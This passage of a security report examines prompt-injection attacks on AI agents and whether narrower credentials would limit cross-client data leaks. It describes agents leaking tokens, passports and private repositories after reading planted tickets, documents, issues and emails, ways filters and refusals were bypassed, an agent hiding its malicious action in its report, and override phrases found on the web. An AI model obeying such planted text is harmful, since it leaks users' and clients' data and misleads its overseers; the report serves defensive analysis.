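Most of the laboratory tests used simulated tools. Security researchers have also planted text in commercial products and in copies of companies' systems, and in several of these demonstrations the agent gave one person's data to another. The researchers played both attacker and victim, mostly with test accounts, so they could see which credential the agent used and what that credential gave access to.

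### Tickets

TrendAI built a small online service with a support agent that read customers' tickets and replied in comments. The service stored tickets and comments in a PostgreSQL database, along with a table of login tokens and keys that the agent's account could read but customers could not.

The agent reached the database through a program built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. The program was supposed to give read-only access, so it ran each query the model wrote inside a transaction in which the database would refuse any change. But PostgreSQL accepts several commands in one query, so a query could end that transaction and then make changes outside it. Datadog, a monitoring company, published this flaw in August 2025, a month after the program was retired. Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, offered the flawed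 version until early 2026, and users downloaded it more than 100,000 times.

On its own the flaw did little harm, because no employee had a reason to type such a query. The planted ticket supplied a reason by setting out an internal procedure that involved looking up the tokens and recording them in the comments. The agent read every token with one database call and used the flaw to write them all into the ticket's comments with another. The attacker then only had to open the ticket. TrendAI reported the package to Docker on 28 January 2026. Docker confirmed the problem two days later and subsequently removed the package.

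The agent didn't need the tokens to answer tickets, so an account without access to that table would have kept them safe. It would also have helped to put the read-only rule in the credential itself. The database accepted the write as soon as the protected transaction ended, so the agent's account evidently had permission to write, and only the connecting program stood in the way. (TrendAI doesn't explain how the agent was going to post its normal replies over a read-only connection, which makes the set-up a little artificial.)

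In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park, a researcher at the same company, is more pessimistic about permissions, writing that role-based access control determines which tables an agent can open but not which rows inside them. This would be a problem for the bookkeeping firm if it kept all 40 clients' invoices in one table. But the stolen tokens were in their own table, and PostgreSQL also has row-level security, which limits the rows an account can see.

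Row-level security only works if the agent's credential is subject to it. In a similar demonstration by the company General Analysis in 2025, a planted support ticket started the attack when a developer asked the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest tickets from a Supabase database. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) points out that the assistant's credential was exempt from the row-level rules. This seems to be the exposure that DCOD lists under Excessive Agency. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported such a leak. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model, found that this reduced the risk without removing it, and now advises developers never to connect an agent directly to live data.

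TrendAI also used a ticket to damage data without stealing any. The agent's only job was to assign each new ticket a priority, and it ran unsupervised on a schedule, but its database account could also change the customer table. After reading the planted ticket, the agent encrypted every customer's email address with a password the attacker had chosen, then set the ticket's priority and reported only the priority change. Customers could no longer log in or reset their passwords. Restricting the account to changing ticket priorities would have prevented this.

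The researchers needed seven versions of the text before one worked reliably, and ChatGPT helped them write it. The final version worked on six models, all from 2025 or earlier. TrendAI expects newer models to refuse this wording but follow a different one. That is plausible given the experiments on rewording, but the company didn't test it.

In Costello's attack on ServiceNow, one agent recruited others. By AppOmni's own account, Costello acted as a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's, and put an instruction in the description of a ticket. An administrator then had an agent process the ticket. That agent could only read and summarise tickets, so it called on a second agent, which could also change them. The second agent copied the contents of someone else's ticket into Costello's, where Costello could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to email records out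 of the company and to make an ordinary user an administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

By default, ServiceNow's agents run with the permissions of whoever starts them. This is close to what Steve Wilson of OWASP recommends, and it normally stops employees from using an agent to see data they couldn't see themselves. It didn't help here because an administrator started the agent on text written by someone who wasn't an administrator. The bookkeeping firm would have the same problem, since its employee can open all 40 ledgers. In Costello's test, a credential limited to the ticket being processed would have prevented the agent from accessing the other ticket.

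When Costello reported the attack, ServiceNow confirmed that it had intended this behaviour and revised its documentation. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* adds that the company would not change the product. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that he found this alarming because the attack relied on default settings, not a bug. Agents that a company publishes in the same place automatically join one team and can find each other. He recommends splitting them into small teams that each have one task, and requiring a person's approval for any tool that changes records or sends email.

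Customers can change both of these settings, so ServiceNow has a point, but they have to know about the settings first. AppOmni reports that even administrators often don't realise that agents find each other in this way. Behaviour that the vendor defends as intended is also unlikely to appear in a vulnerability database, which is another reason to be careful with OWASP's low count of injections.

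### Documents

Vincent AI is a legal research assistant made by vLex. The law firm Jones Walker writes that more than 200,000 firms, bar associations and governments use vLex's platform. In December 2025, the security company PromptArmor tested what would happen if a lawyer uploaded a document from an untrusted source, such as a study of case law found online. Anyone who could publish such a document, or get one to a lawyer, could have planted a prompt injection in it.

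PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes an attack on vLex's Vincent AI. The researchers used white text to hide a false witness statement containing web page code at the end of a document. When they asked Vincent AI to list the document's direct quotations, it listed them accurately, including the false statement. The user's browser treated the code in the answer as part of the vLex page and covered the screen with a copy of the vLex login form, which sent anything typed into it to the attacker.

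During this attack, the assistant only answered the question it was asked. It didn't open any records or call any tools, so giving it a narrower credential would have made no difference. The attacker wanted the lawyer's password, so the loss would depend on what the lawyer's account could open, which may well be the records of every client of the firm. The failure was displaying the model's output as live code, which OWASP covers under Improper Output Handling.

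PromptArmor also got the assistant to output small programs that ran in the lawyer's browser. Since vLex saved the chats, these programs would have run again each time someone opened the conversation, and they could have stolen the token that keeps a user logged in. PromptArmor says it found no way to move data from one vLex customer to another. Before the report came out, vLex made the changes PromptArmor recommended. PromptArmor also advises firms to ban uploads from unverified sources, but a bookkeeping firm can hardly do that, since its work is reading other people's paperwork.

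TrendAI's passport test is closer to the risk of a shared credential. Banks have to check their customers' identities, and many want software to read the documents. In TrendAI's test version, a customer uploaded a picture of a passport, one program turned the picture into text, and an agent picked out the name, date of birth and other details and saved them. The customer then saw the saved record and confirmed it. The agent's account could read and change the whole database, although customers could see only their own records.

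The attacker's passport carried extra text, worded as an administrative note about an incomplete record. The text included a request to enter the details of other recent passports in the field for the issuing authority. It didn't mention any tools, and the agent chose which ones to use. The agent looked up other customers' passports and saved their details in the attacker's record. The bank's confirmation page, which existed for compliance, then displayed those details to the attacker.

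TrendAI used software to write 200 instructions of this kind and tried each on 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. Most of the companies whose models it tested had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in at least one run. TrendAI published no overall success rate and warns against reading the results as a ranking.

The agent only had to add one record, which didn't require reading anyone else's passport. If its credential had let it write the current customer's record and read no others, it could have followed the note and found nothing to copy. The researchers largely agree, blaming the gap between what the customer could do and what the agent could do more than the injection itself. A supplier's statement puts the bookkeeping firm's agent in a similar position, but this agent needs to look records up, so the firm can limit it to one client's records but can't remove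 read access altogether.

### Repositories

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue on a public repository to report a fault or ask for a change. The project's owner will probably read it, but agents now read many of these issues first.

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on users who connect an agent to their GitHub account. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user with one public repository, for a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones. The researchers opened an issue on the game's repository containing planted text. The user then asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code.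 The pull request was public because the game's repository was public. It contained the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could do this because the connection used the user's account, which gave it access to the private repositories as well as the public one. With a token for the game's repository alone, the agent would have had nothing private to publish. By default, the program running the agent asked the user to approve each action, which would have given the user a chance to notice the attack. Invariant Labs says many people turn this off and stop watching.

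The researchers found no fault in the code of GitHub's connector, and argued that GitHub could not fix the problem alone. They recommend limiting an agent to the repositories it needs. They also say that ordinary tokens are often too rigid, and offer their own product, which can block an agent that has used one repository from using another in the same session. For the bookkeeping firm, a similar rule would protect clients much as 40 separate credentials would. But the agent would still hold a credential for everything, so a gap in the rule would expose all the clients again.

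GitHub has since released Agentic Workflows, which lets organisations run agents automatically. In July 2026, the security company Noma published an attack on it called GitLost. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow in Noma's test started whenever somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue and replied in a comment, and it had permission to read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

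Noma's issue looked like a follow-up from a sales executive after a customer meeting. One of its requests was for the contents of a file in a private repository, and the agent posted the file as a public comment. The attacker needed no password or programming skill, only the ability to open an issue and wait for it to be assigned. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) states that Noma ran the attack on its own repositories, and that the model refused the planted request when it stood alone. Noma got past the refusal by adding one linking word at the start, after which the model treated the request as a continuation of its existing task. Rahman and Kim's attacks on GPT-4o similarly succeeded when the wording made the leak look like part of the task.

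The leak depended on both the model's tendency to follow instructions in the issue and its permission to read other repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the flaw has no fix in code, which is probably true of the model's tendency, but an organisation can withdraw the permission. *GitInject* (2026), a research paper that tests injections in live GitHub workflows, describes agents that hold a token for the repository they work on. Holding only such a token would not have prevented the injection, but it would have stopped Noma's agent from opening the private file. The agent could still have published any secret that the workflow could read.

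GitHub had already published advice to give such agents as few permissions as possible and to send their output through a separate, restricted step. Noma asked GitHub to add a warning about keys that cover several repositories. When The Next Web wrote about the case, GitHub had not added the warning or answered questions from the press.

An organisation may give an agent access to several repositories because a fault in one project can originate in another. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, argues that a private repository was never a security boundary of the kind people assumed. It kept code away from outsiders because everyone who could read the code worked for the organisation. That condition no longer holds when an agent reads both the code and text from strangers. The same could be said of the bookkeeping firm's ledgers. Its employees have always been able to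 open all 40, and clients have relied on them not to mix the contents.

### Email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their own mail, files and chat history. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw later named EchoLeak and registered as CVE-2025-32711. Anyone who could send an employee a single email could use it to plant text that made Copilot leak data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

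When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches for related material and adds it to the context window, so the attacker wants the email to match as many questions as possible. Aim Labs wrote a long email covering many ordinary office subjects, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated the planted instruction under each. Once Copilot retrieved the email, the instruction directed it to pick out the most sensitive information in its context window and add it to the URL of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

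Microsoft had protections against each step of this attack. A filter looked for planted instructions, but the researchers addressed theirs to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Other software removed outside links and pictures from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded pictures only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service could be made to contact other sites. Copilot should also have listed the email among its sources, but the researchers instructed it not to.

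People often call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. She did have to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the attacker's email. The attack reached only what was in the context window at that moment, such as the conversation so far and the files Copilot had fetched, not her whole mailbox.

Copilot worked with the employee's own access and was meant to search everything she could open, so an ordinary company had no obviously narrower credential to give it. Ravia writes that no setting available to administrators would have prevented the attack. A bookkeeping firm could limit the exposure by having employees use a separate account for each client. If an employee with access to every client asks about overdue receipts and Copilot fetches files from six of them, all six are exposed. With separate accounts, the attacker can get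 the data of one client at most. Any client whose files are in Copilot's context window is still exposed, and only blocking the route by which data leaves would protect it.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, and Aim Labs published the details on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft told the researchers that no customers had been affected. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, records that analyses published the next day found no use of the flaw by real attackers.

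The security company Zenity attacked a different Microsoft product, Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. Microsoft had promoted it with a video about a customer service agent at the consulting firm McKinsey. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes Zenity's attack on a simplified copy it had built of that agent. The copy read every email that came into a shared inbox, looked up the customer and forwarded the request to the right member of staff. It had a file of staff and their accounts, and a connection to customer records in Salesforce, a widely used sales database.

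The researchers used one email to get the agent to list its files and tools. In a second email, written as a correction to the agent's instructions, they asked for the staff file, and the agent sent the whole file to their address. In a third, they asked for the customer records in Salesforce, and the agent sent those too, without anyone at the company doing anything. Sharbat describes this as the theft of the entire customer database, but each email could carry only dozens of records, so taking a large company's database would have required many emails.

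A narrower credential would have greatly limited the leak. The agent needed only the record of the customer who had written in. If ordinary software had matched the sender to a customer and opened only that record, an unknown sender would have got no customer records, and an attacker who was also a customer would have got only their own. The staff file would still have leaked, because the agent needed it for every email.

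Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the problem critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Sharbat's tests suggest that the fix was mainly a filter that detected the planted text, and he warns that other wordings could get past it. He mainly advises specifying which addresses can trigger the agent. This makes little sense for a public customer service inbox, but the bookkeeping firm could do it because it knows its 40 clients. The restriction would block emails from strangers, but not a supplier's statement that the garden centre forwards in good faith.

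### How much weight the demonstrations can bear

A single working attack proves that a stranger's text can be used to get at somebody else's data, at least in that version of the product with those settings. It can also show that a particular protection is insufficient. ServiceNow's filter was on when Costello's attack worked, and EchoLeak got past Microsoft's protections.

These cases show much less about how often such an attack would work, because researchers publish the attempt that succeeded. TrendAI mentions its six earlier versions, but most write-ups don't report failures, so a reader can't tell an attack that works every time from one that worked once in 50 attempts. The cases therefore don't provide a value of $p$ for the bookkeeping firm's expected loss or show how many attackers are trying. Park calls the ticket scenario "not hypothetical" because people had downloaded the flawed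 program over 100,000 times. But one user may download a program many times, and the figure doesn't show how many copies were connected to an agent that read strangers' tickets.

The researchers also chose the settings in most cases. Noma gave its agent permission to read private repositories, and Zenity let any email start its agent, although it copied a design Microsoft had advertised. Costello's attack is more worrying in this respect because the agents could find each other by default.

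Nearly all of these demonstrations come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. AppOmni lists its own monitoring product among its key findings, and Invariant Labs calls ordinary tokens too rigid just before it recommends its own software. These companies benefit from dramatic examples and from remedies that a customer can't set up for free. That is a good reason to doubt their dramatic descriptions and their estimates of how widespread a problem is, but a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks worked. Docker and Microsoft confirmed the flaws reported to them, vLex changed its product, and ServiceNow agreed that its agents behaved as Costello described. The vendor has confirmed less about GitLost, but Noma published a record of the run.

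EchoLeak worked against a system based on GPT-4, and the 2025 GitHub case used Claude 4 Opus. Newer models refuse many more planted instructions, but upgrading the model doesn't narrow an agent's permissions, and GitLost worked on a product released in 2026.

The table compares the cases. Its last column gives the likely effect of limiting the credential to the task at hand. Most of these entries are inferences from the set-up, because the researchers didn't repeat the attack with a limited credential.

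| Case | Who could plant the text | What the agent was asked to do | Credential | Whose data leaked, and how | Vendor's response | Effect of a narrower credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI's support agent, 2026 | Any customer who could open a ticket | Answer the ticket | Database account that could read the token table | Login tokens and keys, in a comment on the ticket | Docker removed the flawed package | Would have protected the tokens |
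| Supabase, 2025 | Anyone who could submit a support message | List the latest tickets | Database role exempt from row-level rules | Private records, in a field the attacker could read | Advised against connecting agents to live data | Would have limited the loss |
| ServiceNow, 2025 | A user who could open tickets but not read other people's | Process the ticket | The administrator's own permissions | Another user's ticket, copied into the attacker's | Called the behaviour intended; revised its documentation | Would have protected the other ticket |
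| Vincent AI, 2025 | Anyone whose document a lawyer might upload | List the quotations in a document | None used | The lawyer's password, through a false login form | Fixed before publication | None for the agent; a narrower account for the lawyer would limit what the password opens |
| TrendAI's passport check, 2026 | Any customer who uploaded a passport | Save the passport's details | Account that could read and change the whole database | Other customers' passport details, on the attacker's confirmation page | None; TrendAI built the system | Would have protected the other customers |
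| GitHub connector, 2025 | Anyone who could open an issue | Look at the open issues | The user's account, covering public and private repositories | The user's private data, in a public pull request | None reported; Invariant Labs said GitHub could not fix it alone | Would have protected the private repositories |
| GitLost, 2026 | Anyone who could open an issue | Respond to the issue | Permission to read the organisation's other repositories | The organisation's private file, in a public comment | GitHub had not added Noma's proposed warning when The Next Web reported the case | Would have protected the private file |
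| EchoLeak, 2025 | Anyone who could email the employee | Answer the employee's question | The employee's own access | Her organisation's data in the context window, through a picture's address | Fixed before publication | Little in an ordinary company; in a firm with many clients, would limit the loss to one |
| Copilot Studio, 2025 | Anyone who could email the inbox | Forward customers' requests to staff | Connection to all customer records | Customer records and a staff file, in an email to the attacker | Fixed in two months; paid $8,000 | Would have protected the customer records but not the staff file |

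## What has been observed in real attacks, breaches and practice

In the demonstrated attacks, researchers planted the text themselves and mostly owned the data that leaked. Evidence about real attackers has to come instead from searches of the public web for planted instructions, investigations of breaches at companies that serve many customers, and information about how firms set up their agents' credentials. Each source covers only part of the bookkeeping firm's risk.

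### Planted instructions on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues reported one of these searches in April 2026. From Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, they processed about half of the October 2025 edition, which covered 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which they had collected from earlier research and varied with synonyms. They also took two smaller sets of pages from Censys and Shodan, search services that scan for machines connected to the internet.

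The search produced 31,206 matches, of which the researchers confirmed 15,387 as real. A tutorial on prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack, so the researchers grouped similar matches, and two reviewers checked whether the text worked as an instruction to an AI system or merely quoted one. The researchers accepted every match in server headers without this check, because headers ordinarily have no reason to contain such phrases. These matches make up about half of the confirmed instances.

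Researchers confirmed planted text on 9,676 pages from 285 hosts in Common Crawl alone, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. They also found that 66% of archived copies of the same pages from a year earlier already contained the text.

Site operators wrote 81% of the instances in Common Crawl themselves. Another 18% were in material that sites publish for others, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in user comments. The pot supplier's note is more like the job advertisements and comments, because its author plants text in a channel that belongs to someone else. Such planting was a small part of what the researchers found.

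They also sorted the texts by aim. A text could have more than one aim, so the counts add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Instances | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this content |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a particular word in the answer |
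| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore previous instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
| Obtain data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret |

Most of these people were trying to annoy, block or detect the programs that collect web pages. They tried to get data in only 13 instances, nine of them for the system prompt and four for secrets. These attempts were aimed mainly at customer-support agents, which are similar to the agent the bookkeeping firm runs.

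If the clients' 4,000 customers and suppliers each send one document a month, the firm's agent reads 48,000 documents a year. As a rough estimate, at the web's rate of one in 124,000, it would read planted text about once every two and a half years. At the web's lower rate for text that seeks data, it would read such text about once in 3,000 years. The earlier calculation assumed that four of the 40 clients receive planted text in a year, which is about ten times the web's rate for planted text of any kind and about 12,000 times its rate for text that seeks data.

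So the earlier assumption may be far too high. But the rate on the web is a poor substitute for a measurement of invoices and tickets, and its most obvious errors make it too low. Common Crawl doesn't contain private correspondence or most pages behind a login, and a site could show its planted text only to AI agents and hide it from the archive's crawler. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for these reasons, and because their search missed images and most text in other languages.

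The choice of search phrases may also have biased the results towards crude attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instances openly tried to replace the model's task, and they suggest that defences should look for this pattern first. But a search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" will mostly find open attempts. It would miss disguised requests like those that worked on GPT-4o in Rahman and Kim's experiments. For example, a supplier's note about reconciling accounts would not need to contain any of the 3,963 phrases.

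In the study, researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing planted instructions. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, and 50 of those 81 involved small models. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it, for instance by switching to German. The study doesn't identify any victims. Its models had no tools and no records to leak, so it tested only whether planted text can change a summary, which is an early step in an attack but far short of a breach.

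### What security companies have found

Google also searched several editions of Common Crawl for prompt injections. It first matched known phrases, then used its Gemini model to check whether each text seemed out of place on its page, and then had people review the results. Most of the first matches were educational material. The remaining texts were mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, guidance for AI summaries and requests that AI systems stay away.

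A small number of the texts were written to obtain data, and the example Google published was a website author's experiment. Google didn't find significant numbers of the more advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale. This is probably the most informative negative result available, because working attack methods were public and the people planting text on websites mostly hadn't copied them.

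The 32% rise in malicious cases over three months, mentioned earlier, also comes from this search. Google gives no underlying counts, so the number could have risen from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use their own agents to cut costs. That forecast is reasonable, but the search supports only the small upward trend.

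Forcepoint, a security company, takes a much more alarming view. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes texts that the company's researchers found on ten live websites.

| What the text asked an AI system to do | Where it was |
|---|---|
| Send a secret API key and not analyse the code | Comment in the page's code |
| Refuse to answer on copyright grounds, or write a poem about corn | Element that browsers don't display |
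| Open an administration page for a supposed security assessment | Comment in the page's code |
| Send the user to the site's own address | Tiny, nearly transparent letters |
| Credit the author, suggest hiring him, and repeat the word "cows" | Undisplayed paragraph in the footer |
| Delete a directory, apparently of backups | Visible text |
| Send $5,000 through PayPal | Comment in the page's code |
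| Produce text of the site's choosing, possibly to test which systems respond | Text hidden from view with a standard style setting |
| Refuse to respond, prompted by an imitation of an Anthropic control code | Comment in the page's code |
| Donate through a payment link | Descriptive metadata |

The requests for money are worryingly specific. The text with the PayPal link gives the amount and the buttons to press, and an agent with a saved payment account might be able to make the payment. Other entries seem less likely to be criminal. The first one mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so it may belong to an exercise. The corn poem and the cows look like a site owner's jokes aimed at AI crawlers.

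Sewani writes that every case ends with "a real-world action", but his evidence is only the pages and their code. He identifies no agent that read the texts, no completed payment and no key that anyone lost. He also infers organised tooling from wording that recurs on different sites. Copying would explain this equally well, because phrases like these have circulated publicly for years. Repetition can also make an instruction seem more widespread than it is. Khodayari and colleagues counted 1,262 copies of an instruction to send the user to another address, worded much like the one in Forcepoint's list, all on a single host.

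Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has also reported finding hidden instructions on live websites it monitors. It opens its article with a notice that AI agents should treat the examples as educational and not follow them. A simple search for planted instructions could easily count this notice as one, although it is meant to protect the agents that read it.

This evidence shows that people plant instructions where AI systems will read them, and that a few are after money or secrets. None of these searches shows that an agent obeyed such instructions and harmed someone, but they wouldn't be expected to, because a crawler collects the page and doesn't observe the agents that visit it.

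### The theft of Drift's tokens

Breaches are much better documented, since the victims have to investigate them. The breach most similar to the bookkeeping firm's situation happened in 2025 at Salesloft, a sales software company. Its product Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on a company's website. To pass on information from these chats, Drift connected to each customer's other systems, most often the sales database Salesforce, and held an OAuth token for each connection. An OAuth token is a credential that lets one program act inside another on a customer's behalf, without the customer's password.

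According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud service and obtained the tokens for customers' connections. Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens between 8 August and at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They counted the records first, then copied user details and support cases, and afterwards searched the copies for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

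Counts of the victims differ. Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that he knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". In September, The Hacker News (2025) put the number of companies that had confirmed they were affected at 22. These figures are compatible. The figure of 700 is an estimate of exposure, which doesn't always lead to data loss, and 22 is a minimum for confirmed harm, because a company can lose data without announcing it.

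In the Drift breach, attackers stole tokens from the systems behind the chat agent. They did not trick the agent itself, and the theft would have worked equally well if Drift had been an ordinary contact form. The breach is often cited as a warning about AI agents, including in a CyberScoop headline, but it is not evidence that agents follow planted text.

Tyler McLellan, another Google analyst, told CyberScoop that with a single token stolen from Salesloft, the attackers could get the tokens for any organisation linked to Drift. The customers had separate tokens, much like 40 credentials for 40 clients, but this didn't protect them because one token gave access to the place where Salesloft stored them. For the bookkeeping firm, the case is at least as much a warning about where it stores 40 credentials as about the danger of having only one.

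Two details support narrower access. First, the attackers also used stolen tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but Larsen and colleagues note that the tokens gave access only to accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not to the rest of the company's mail. Second, Mandiant, the Google-owned company that investigated for Salesloft, confirmed that Drift's systems were technically separate from Salesloft's main product and found no sign of anything beyond limited reconnaissance there.

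### Kaseya and its customers' customers

Managed service providers run computers and networks for other businesses, usually small ones. Many use Kaseya's VSA program to install updates and manage their clients' machines from one place. Like a bookkeeping firm's agent that reads clients' ledgers, VSA gives an outside firm a single route into all its clients.

On 2 July 2021, attackers used previously unknown flaws in Kaseya's VSA to get past its login check. According to Kaseya's incident report, quoted by TechTarget, they then used VSA's standard functions to spread ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays). They did not need to alter Kaseya's code, because VSA already distributes software to clients' machines. Kaseya (2021) reports that it was first warned at about 2 p.m. that day and began shutting down access within the hour.

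By then the damage was widespread. In a statement reproduced by Rapid7 (2021), Kaseya said that the attackers had directly compromised fewer than 60 of its customers, all of which ran VSA on their own servers, and that fewer than 1,500 businesses further down the chain were affected. Gately (2021) reports in *Kaseya Ransomware Attack 'Going to Be Another SolarWinds'* that about 50 customers were breached, 35 of them managed service providers. If all the businesses further down were clients of those 35, the average was at most about 43 affected clients per provider, compared with the bookkeeping firm's total of 40 clients, though some providers may have had many more.

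These figures come from Kaseya, which had good reason to keep them low. The attackers, a group called REvil, had reason to exaggerate and claimed to have infected more than a million devices. That claim doesn't contradict Kaseya's figures, which count businesses rather than devices. The basic facts don't depend on either party, because guidance from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also describes an attack on managed service providers and their customers through a flaw in VSA (*Kaseya Ransomware Attack*). US prosecutors later charged a 22-year-old Ukrainian (U.S. Department of Justice, *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya*).

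The Kaseya attack is good evidence that shared access can spread harm. The attackers broke into about 50 to 60 organisations and harmed up to 1,500. Most of those businesses had no dealings with Kaseya and could do nothing to protect themselves. The case also resembles the confused deputy problem, because the harmful commands used VSA's intended functions.

The comparison with an agent fails in two other ways. A single Kaseya-style attack is more destructive than a planted note, because the attackers controlled the VSA server and could issue any command. The pot supplier can only leave a note and hope that the model follows it, and the agent can read the firm's ledgers but can't change them. Prompt injection is harder to get rid of, because Kaseya could repair its flaw and send customers a patch, whereas no patch removes a model's tendency to follow text.

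### Lilli and Asana

In March 2026, the security company Codewall reported that it had used SQL injection, rather than prompt injection, to enter Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform. McKinsey said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data.

Codewall's account drew criticism, and some of the disagreement arises because the parties are describing different things. An intruder who gets into a database may open very little of what they could. Codewall, as a security company, benefits from describing how much an intruder could open, while McKinsey's statement concerns how much was actually opened. The case supports the modest conclusion that a platform holding a consultancy's questions and documents in one place is an attractive target, and that an ordinary web flaw can be enough to get in. It is not evidence that a model misused its access, and McKinsey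 says no client data was lost.

In 2025, a bug in the server that connected AI tools to customers' accounts at Asana, a project management software company, allowed data to cross from one customer to another. The bug was in the software that was supposed to keep customers' data separate, and no prompt injection or attacker was needed to trigger it.

The Asana case applies to the bookkeeping firm whichever design it chooses. Even with 40 credentials, the firm relies on the accounting system to return only client 17's records for client 17's credential, and a similar fault there would mix the clients' data. But the case does not support the claim that a shared credential makes such faults more likely or more serious, because Asana's customers were separate organisations with separate accounts.

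### How firms set up their agents' credentials

The danger is mostly theoretical if few firms give an agent one credential for many clients. The best indirect evidence of how common this is comes from measurements of the permissions accounts actually have, such as the study of excessive permissions in GitHub workflows cited earlier. That evidence is limited because the workflows are mostly ordinary programs rather than AI agents, and excessive permission within one organisation is different from access to several clients. Salesloft's repairs after the breach also suggest that a company holding credentials for hundreds of others had been working with wider access than it needed. It stopped using personal access tokens to get into its GitHub account, shortened login sessions on internal systems and reduced privileges to the lowest levels necessary.

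Surveys are a more direct way to find out, but "shared" can mean several things in a questionnaire. A firm might have five agents that use one key, or a service account that both staff and software log into. Security teams dislike both because the logs don't show who did what, but neither necessarily gives access to more than one client's data.

Firms' answers about shared credentials can differ widely from their actual risk. The bookkeeping firm's only agent has its own service account, so the firm could truthfully say that its agents don't share credentials, even though that account gives access to 40 companies' ledgers. Another firm might run three agents on one key for a single client and have to say that its agents do share credentials. A percentage for "shared API keys" or "shared service accounts" therefore measures how firms identify their agents, and it could be much higher or lower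 than the share of firms that give an agent one credential for many clients.

A useful survey would measure how many clients' records an agent can open during one task. It would also need to sample firms that work for several clients, such as accountants, law firms and IT providers, since a company that handles only its own data can't have this problem. The sponsor matters too, because a company that sells identity-management software gains from a high figure and usually chooses the survey's wording.

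### Has anyone seen the full combination?

None of the real incidents combines a planted instruction, a credential that opens several clients' data, and the loss of that data. The instructions planted on public websites are real, but searches have not linked any to a victim. The Drift and Kaseya attacks harmed many customers through one access point, but neither required deceiving a model. The attacks with all three elements, such as TrendAI's passport test and Zenity's emails to a Copilot Studio agent, are demonstrations that researchers ran on systems they had built.

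The absence of a known case is some evidence that such attacks are rare, because criminals have had the methods since 2025 at the latest, and a theft from dozens of companies at once would be hard to keep quiet if somebody noticed it. Criminals may also prefer easier methods, such as using stolen tokens, as in the Drift case.

The strength of the evidence depends on whether anyone would notice misuse. Drift's customers had a good way to check for it, because Drift's legitimate requests came from a known set of internet addresses. Salesloft could therefore tell customers to treat a request from any other address as suspicious. It also published the names the attackers' software had used to identify itself. The logs survived even though the attackers had deleted their query jobs.

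If a supplier's note misled an agent into stealing client data, the agent's requests would still come from the bookkeeping firm's usual address and software, so neither would reveal the theft. To find it, someone would have to compare each lookup with the task it was supposed to serve and notice, for example, that the agent had opened a plumber's payroll while working on a garden centre's ticket. A firm whose logs record only the service account and the time can't make that comparison, so it wouldn't know there was a theft to report.

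## What separating clients prevents and what it leaves open

There is no direct experiment or known case to draw on, so the best way to compare credential arrangements is to trace a planted note through the bookkeeping firm's software and find where each would stop it.

### One hidden note in three versions of the firm

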